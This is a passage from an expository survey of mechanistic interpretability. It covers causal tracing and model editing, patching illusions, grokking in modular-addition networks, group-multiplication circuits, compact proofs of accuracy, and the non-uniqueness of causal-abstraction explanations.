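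ROME alone is a weak test, because its scores are so high that they leave tracing little to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, a successor that spreads the change over several layers, and constrained retraining of either one layer or five. They combined these methods with five goals, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Goal | What the edit does |
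|---|---|
| Insert an error | Makes "Sweden" more probable |
| Reverse the tracing | Makes the answer from the noisy run more probable |
| Erase the fact | Makes "Spain" less probable |
| Amplify the fact | Makes "Spain" more probable |
| Force the fact | Makes "Spain" more probable despite noise in the subject |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Although this left much of the variation unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to force the fact, the task most like causal tracing. Results were similar for ROME in GPT-2 XL and on another set of facts.

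Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing tests which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas editing tests which weights can be changed to alter the answer. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. In these experiments, "erasing" a fact only meant making the correct answer less probable, which an edit can do without removing the fact.

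This is a good defence of causal tracing, but it means successful edits no longer support the tracing results. If ROME works about as well in layers where tracing finds little sign of a fact, its success at layer 6 is not evidence that layer 6 held the fact.

### A patch that opens a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way in which an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. Networks often represent a property by a combination of units, which one can picture as a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers therefore patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activity alone. If *h* is the activity on the current input, *h*′ the activity on another input and *v* a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

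*h* + ((*h*′ − *h*) · *v*)*v*

Consider a small network, adapted from theirs, that simply outputs its input *x*. A direct route carries *x* to the output. Alongside it is a component with two units. The first holds a copy of *x*, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, but would affect the output if it became active:

output = *x* + 2*h*₂

We now run the network on the input 1 and patch in activity from a run on the input 5. The component's activity is (1, 0) on the input 1 and (5, 0) on the input 5.

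| Patch | Component's activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Whole component | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Along the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2), and adding it to (1, 0) gives (3, 2). The output is then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Without the patch, the component contributes nothing to the output. The patch uses the difference in the first unit, which carries *x*, to change the second unit, which affects the output. A researcher who searched for a direction with this effect might wrongly conclude that the component normally carries *x* to the output.

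Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found an example in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, to look for the signal that determines which position the name movers attend to. They searched both the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The table shows how much each patch reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

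| Location | Whole activity | Trained direction | Trained direction without the part that later stages ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction behaves like the one in the small network. Patching along it has a considerable effect, but patching the whole layer does not. Most of the effect also depends on activity that the layer's output weights map to zero. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The team also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the layer has learned.

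Such directions are probably common. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect the rest of the model. Some of these dimensions will often contain information about the input.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this explains the results of Hase and colleagues. A rank-one edit and a patch along one direction both add a fixed vector to an MLP layer's output, scaled by how far the layer's activity lies along some direction. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues constructed closely related interventions on a single direction, which had similar effects to the edits in layers 20–35. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by detecting the subject from activity that normally has no effect on the output and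 using a new pathway to produce the new answer. This is acceptable in an editing method, which is meant to change the model, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the original fact.

### Are these cases illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activity normally varies along directions that don't affect the next stage, so even a correct direction will usually contain a part that has no effect. They see Makelov and colleagues' result as a discovery about how networks distribute information.

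They argue this with the same small network, treating the direct route as a third unit in the layer. The activity is then (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Both sides agree that the third unit, whose direction is (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. But removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

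This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this three-unit layer affects the output, and removing the ignored part always leaves that direction. The test cannot distinguish the two cases here with or without rescaling, although it gave very different results for the two locations in GPT-2.

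Makelov and colleagues themselves note that one can redescribe the small network with rotated axes so that the "illusory" direction takes the place of the third unit. The disagreement depends partly on whether the boundaries between a model's components are meaningful. If they are not, the network has no single correct route. Makelov and colleagues argue that the boundaries do matter in real models, because attention heads and MLP layers tend to have different functions.

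Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. A more damaging objection is that, in separate experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may mean no more than "give the other prompt's answer". The comparison with ROME did not use directions trained in this way, so the objection does not apply to it.

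Further experiments could help decide between the two readings. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP layer might carry two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out. If so, the signals should stop cancelling on some ordinary sentences, or when some earlier part of the model is ablated. Blocking one of the signals should also change the model's behaviour without any patch. If the route is dormant, blocking it should change the model's behaviour only during the patch. The experiment with random weights favours the dormant reading, because training did not set those weights and so cannot have arranged a cancellation in them.

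Showing that a patch creates unnatural activity would not be enough, because the signal can still reach the output by its usual route. This happens in the three-unit version of the network when we patch only the third unit, which gives (1, 0, 5), a pattern that no input produces.

### Planting hidden routes

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes between harmless departures from natural activity and "pernicious" ones, which can activate hidden pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can tell the two apart. They planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights, and these pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether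 the success had depended on them.

The distance between patched activity and any natural activity was a poor warning sign of wrong-route successes. In a task about "he" and "she", it scored 0.21–0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen did better by forcing units later in the network back into the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This scored 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, but much lower when only the *combination* of activity was unusual. A refined version helped in some models but remained close to chance in others.

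Trained searches readily used the planted pathways. In the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed units outside their usual ranges, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. This shows that searches can use such pathways, but not how often they do so in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen designed the pathways to be usable. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task when the researchers barred the search from the directions carrying the genuine signal. These checks cannot rule out hidden pathways that keep every unit within its usual range.

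Papers that use patching rarely discuss the possibility of dormant pathways in full. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the absence of such pathways among the assumptions behind these studies. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them.

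### Controlling a behaviour and explaining it

The gap between control and explanation also appears outside fact editing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an earlier study that had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and then adjusted their activity to make its answers more truthful. With the original adjustments, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the probes had located the behavior. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the adjustments for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and almost as well as retraining the output weights of all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

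A fair comparison with random locations therefore has to use the best edit for each location. The chosen heads may still carry special information, and they kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But a trained edit can itself add enough information to work in many locations.

A decision can also be clearly localised but hard to change. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs in five models' mathematics. In all five, the preference for the written sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then tried to reverse the errors by subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream, which worked for between 4% and 93% of errors, depending on the model and task. It reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in one test of Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4, even though the decision in Phi-4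 was at least as clearly localised. Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers and favours the chosen sign by a much larger margin, which probably explains its resistance, although one resistant model is weak evidence for a general rule.

Where the intervention worked, it controlled which sign the models wrote, regardless of which sign the mathematics required. It corrected wrong minus signs but also turned correct ones into errors, so it did not make the models better at choosing signs.

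Knowing the location can still be useful. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared retraining AI agents on human corrections with and without restricting the changes to layers identified by causal tests. In a Qwen model, restricted retraining adjusted 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million, reduced the need for correction almost as much, and did less damage to behaviour that had been satisfactory. However, the study found no general rule across five model families for when such restrictions help.

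The route an edit takes through the model may not matter to someone who only wants a different answer, but it matters more if other answers should change as well. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to update others that logically depend on it. ROME also works in only one direction. An edit that moves the Space Needle to another city does not change the model's answer to a prompt about Seattle's iconic landmark.

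## Networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition starts again from zero when the total reaches the modulus, as hours do on a clock, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can list them all, which they cannot do for the prompts that draw on a language model's knowledge of Seattle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a small transformer's weights and activity to work out how it does these sums. Unlike the account of how GPT-2 picks out "Mary", their explanation covers the whole task and gives a formula for the score of every possible answer.

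The network has one layer of four attention heads, followed by an MLP layer of 512 units. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it learned to answer the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

### Adding by rotation

The network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles:

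1. It turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. It combines the two pairs to find the position of the sum, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

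Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with a frequency of 1. The number 3 sits at 154° and 5 at 257°. Their angles add up to 411°, which is one full turn plus 51°, the position of 1. The scores cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7) agree:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores well at all of them.

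Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence for this account:

- The codes for the input numbers contain only six sizeable frequencies out of a possible 56, and later parts of the network use five of these. Attention and unit activity also rise and fall periodically as the inputs change.
- The weights that lead from the MLP units to the answers reduce almost entirely to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Five cosine terms explain 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits.
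- Of the 512 units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.
- Ablating any of the five frequencies from the logits makes the network much worse, while ablating any of the others does no harm.

The first three lines of evidence describe the network's weights and activity, and only the last is an intervention. It ablates a pattern that many units share, which ablating one unit at a time could not isolate. The team ran similar ablations and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

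| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activity with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the MLP layer's activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The ten patterns are therefore necessary, and they still reproduce the behaviour when the researchers remove everything else from the MLP layer's activity. This removal even reduces the loss, which suggests that the rest is noise rather than a missing part of the mechanism. The explanation is least complete at the second step. The researchers derived the formulas for the units by fitting curves to their activity, so the formulas describe the result of the multiplication better than they explain how the units multiply.

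The explanation also helped account for grokking. Tracking the five frequencies during training showed that the network built the rotation mechanism gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. This accuracy jumped only afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised.

### The clock and the pizza

A slightly different network can get the same answers in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and found it in a transformer with ordinary attention. In a second network, they fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, which left the attention layer unable to multiply. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two inputs' points. *On the geometry and topology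 of representations* (2025) describes the difference as adding angles versus adding vectors.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line a midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the "pizza". Its scores are

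|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7 show the effect:

| Pair | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
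| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into two measurements. *Distance irrelevance* is how much the right answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. It should be low for the pizza, and it was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the other. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each input's code. It should be high for the pizza, which uses only the sum of the codes, and lower for the clock, which multiplies them. It was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the other.

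The team confirmed the distinction by removing all but one circle from the input codes. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, even though the network was not using the clock. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have accepted 75% as a good but imperfect fit.

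Many networks fit neither description neatly. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, though some apparently used both. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6–12% among networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not fully explain.

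Whether clock and pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out one abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. Both combine several frequencies so that only one answer scores well on all of them. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which version it uses.

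Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if one orders the numbers as powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies by adding exponents, much as the clock adds numbers. Ablating the ordinary frequencies would probably have hidden this structure, because they would all have looked important.

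### Three accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, in which *ab* means doing shuffle *b* and then shuffle *a*. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this group and others. They concluded that the networks represent *a* and *b* as matrices, multiply them, and score each answer *c* by the trace of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹. Here *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case.

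The simplest matrices for card shuffles have a trace equal to the number of cards that stay in place. With five cards, the trace for *abc*⁻¹ is 5 only if *c* equals *ab*. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a version whose trace is one less, together with a signal for whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. These two components explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. Ablating the part of the hidden units' activity corresponding to the main matrix for *ab* raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while ablating the parts for *a* and *b* alone made no difference.

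Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that most units respond to cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of shuffles that all move a card from one given position to another. For example, one unit might test whether *ab* moves a card from position 5 to position 1. Shuffle *b* first moves the card from position 5 to a middle position, and *ab* passes the test if *a* then moves it to position 1. The unit assigns the five possible middle positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so its two inputs cancel exactly when the position *b* moves the card to is the one from which *a* moves a card to position 1. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and ending positions, are enough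 to identify any shuffle.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues point out that a network which counts the cosets shared by *ab* and *c* will also produce scores that follow the trace. For the simplest cosets, the count and the trace are the same, because the number of cards that *ab* and *c* send to the same place is also the number that *abc*⁻¹ leaves where it is. The two teams disagreed about whether the network multiplies matrices to produce the scores. Stander and colleagues found no sign of this except in the odd-or-even signal.

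They then tested the coset account with interventions on 128 networks, and the results matched their predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these, because it needs smaller groups inside the main one, and addition modulo a prime has none of any use. The results were similar anyway:

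| Intervention | Accuracy on shuffles | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the codes of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's code | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that tends to raise unit activity | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that tends to lower it | 98% | 83.2% |

Stander and colleagues had also replaced the units' ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. The loss fell, which they argued the matrix account did not predict. The loss also fell in the addition networks. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it only weakly because a network with a different mechanism responded in the same way.

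Wu and colleagues' explanation combines the two. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. For the main matrices in the card task, this set contains five evenly spaced vectors, and the network has at least one unit for each of their 25 ordered pairs. Each unit's input weights have both Chughtai and colleagues' matrix structure and Stander and colleagues' coset structure. Both teams had described individual units correctly but not shown precisely how the units combine to produce the answer.

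The new account also explained why networks learn one type of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another of the same size. The first type needs a set of only five vectors, and so 25 units, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 units.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A program uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, but the guaranteed accuracy will then usually be low or zero.

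How good a proof is depends on its length, which the researchers estimate from the amount of computation, and its tightness, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats length as a measure of an explanation's simplicity and tightness as a measure of its accuracy. Trying every input gives a perfectly tight but very long proof, while the claim that accuracy is at least 0% needs almost no proof but is useless.

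Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copy whatever they attend to. The team wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
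|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to group inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention calculation further | 2 million | 31.6% |

The shorter proofs give looser bounds because they have to cover whatever the explanation leaves out. A faithfulness score is computed by replacing unexplained activity with typical values, but a proof has to hold even for the most harmful values possible. Each approximation may leave only a small error, but if nobody knows how the errors combine, the proof has to allow for all of them reinforcing one another. In one case this made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless.

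For the card-shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues first build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They then calculate the right answer's lead over every other answer in that network, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the differences could change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be correct, but if they could change it by 6, the proof guarantees nothing for that input. Under the new explanation, all pairs of shuffles are equivalent, so a single run of the idealised network gives the lead for every pair.

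The team applied this method to 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half, so the average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out to depart from the explanation, for instance because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues learned that their understanding was incomplete only when the proofs failed. But they caution that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The coset account got a guarantee of 0%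 even though its main observation about the units was correct.

Proofs can also fill gaps in an explanation. Wu and colleagues describe work by Yip, Agrawal and Gross on how units in modular-addition networks carry out the multiplication step. Each unit handles a slightly different angle, and their combined output approximates an integral proportional to the pizza algorithm's score. The researchers used this to quickly calculate limits on the networks' errors.

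### What a proof leaves open

A compact proof guarantees that the network is accurate, but it does not show that the explanation behind the proof is the only correct one. Any rival explanation must also be consistent with the network's accuracy, so proving that accuracy cannot rule out any of them.

A proof that is both short and tight is better evidence, because it usually shows that the real weights are close to those of the idealised network. This counts against any rival explanation that requires very different weights. It does not decide between two descriptions of the same weights, such as one in terms of traces and another in terms of the number of matching cards. A different explanation could also lead to a shorter proof. Compact proofs therefore meet part of the standard of explanatory sufficiency. They test how completely an explanation accounts for performance, but they do not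 exclude every relevant rival.

In June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reported an attempt to scale the method up to a whole language model, which nobody had yet done. The model has 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories. Previously, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The study outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe activity in many layers. The resulting guarantees were useful within a single MLP layer but worthless for the model as a whole.

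The main obstacle was that features interact. The proof treats each unit as if its largest feature alone determined its activity, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplied only 30% of the unit's input on average. Penalising interactions during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the model's activity. Raising it further made the description less accurate.

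*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, for circuits in image-recognition networks. Its algorithms use neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs, or while activity outside the circuit varies within set limits. The circuits found in GPT-2 lacked such a guarantee because researchers had tested them only on samples of sentences. The guarantee covers a circuit's outputs but not what its parts compute.

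## Several explanations that fit the same network

Researchers can check what a network's parts compute, and not only what it outputs, by comparing it step by step with a proposed algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. This test is demanding, but many different explanations of the same network can pass it.

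### Swapping one step of an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm decides whether the first pair matches (*B*₁) and whether the second does (*B*₂), then answers "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree.

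A small network, simplified from theirs, can do this task with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has four hidden units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

The network outputs "yes" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *h*₃ + *h*₄. Suppose a researcher proposes that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together stand for *B*₁, with "match" meaning that both are 0.

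An interchange intervention tests this proposal. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm, replacing *B*₁'s value on the base with its value on the source. This is activation patching in which the algorithm specifies exactly what the patched network should output.

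| | Base (0, 1, 1, 1) | Source (0, 0, 1, 0) | Base with *B*₁ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*₁ | Differ | Match | Match |
| *B*₂ | Match | Differ | Match |
| Algorithm's answer | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden units | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Network's answer | No | No | Yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The 16 possible inputs form 256 combinations of base and source, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, so accuracy is 100%. If the researcher had proposed that *h*₁ alone stands for *B*₁, accuracy would be only 65.6%. In the table's example, swapping *h*₁ alone changes nothing, because *h*₂ carries the difference between the first two inputs.

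### Learning where the variables are

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units and mix it with others. Suppose two units hold *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, where *p* and *q* are the algorithm's variables. The base has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which gives the activity (1, 1), and the source has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, which gives (1, −1). Changing only *p* to its source value should produce (0, 0). Swapping the first unit changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both variables. Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 0).

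Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable. The method rotates the layer's activity, swaps the chosen dimensions between two inputs, rotates the result back and lets the network finish running. It then adjusts the rotation, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects, a rotation fitted the algorithm, although no assignment of variables to sets of units did.

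The search finds an alignment only for the algorithm the researchers propose. Even if the score is perfect, a different algorithm, or the same algorithm in a different part of the network, might have scored just as well.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied that question using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The team used two methods to look for explanations made of logic gates, such as "and" and "or".

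One approach starts with the circuit. The researchers tried every subset of the network's parts and kept those that computed XOR by themselves. They then looked for ways to label each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activity. The other approach starts with the algorithm. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for units that aligned perfectly with the gates under interchange interventions.

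| What the team counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that computed XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations of each circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithms that aligned perfectly, out of two tested | 2 |
| Perfect alignments of those two algorithms | 159 |

Together, the two approaches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units.

Many of these explanations probably differ only slightly. A circuit only had to give the right answers, so the 85 include circuits with unnecessary parts. Some algorithms are also nearly the same algorithm in different notation. In another XOR network, the team tested all 56 formulas that a network of that depth could implement, and four aligned perfectly. One was "at least one input, and not both" and another was "not (both or neither)". These two aligned with the same units and differed only in which level of activity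 counted as 1. The other two added steps that don't change the answer.

Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit, a unit received signals from two earlier units, which the researchers had labelled "not both inputs" and "neither input". The unit's activity fitted both an "or" gate and a gate that copies the first signal. These gates differ only if the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, which would require both inputs to be on and off at the same time. An interchange intervention could create that combination of signals and perhaps rule out one interpretation, but the circuit-first approach doesn't use such interventions.

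Méloux and colleagues found that the location of a computation was ambiguous, because either of two units could represent "at least one input". As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

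Training one network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But the problem also occurs in networks larger than the ones with six hidden units. In one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the team found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, provided that:

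- one could list all the possible inputs, as is true of texts and digital images;
- no layer responds to two different inputs with identical activity;
- at every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a different pattern of activity in every layer. An unrestricted map can therefore work like a lookup table that lists, for each pattern, the values the algorithm's variables would have on the input that produced it.

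The map must also handle interchange interventions, which combine a value from one input with values from another. It has to turn each new combination back into network activity, and it can use any unused pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There is always an unused pattern available, because uncountably many patterns lead to each answer and there are only countably many combinations. The map therefore performs all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only converts a pattern into an answer.

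To see whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, a small reversible neural network. They first tested it on networks trained to compare pairs. The three-step algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones when they used rotations, which would suggest that the later layer no longer kept the two comparisons in an accessible form. The fit was nearly perfect in all three layers when they used the flexible map. This map also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

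The team then used the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With flexible maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem also occurs in models that the theorem doesn't cover.

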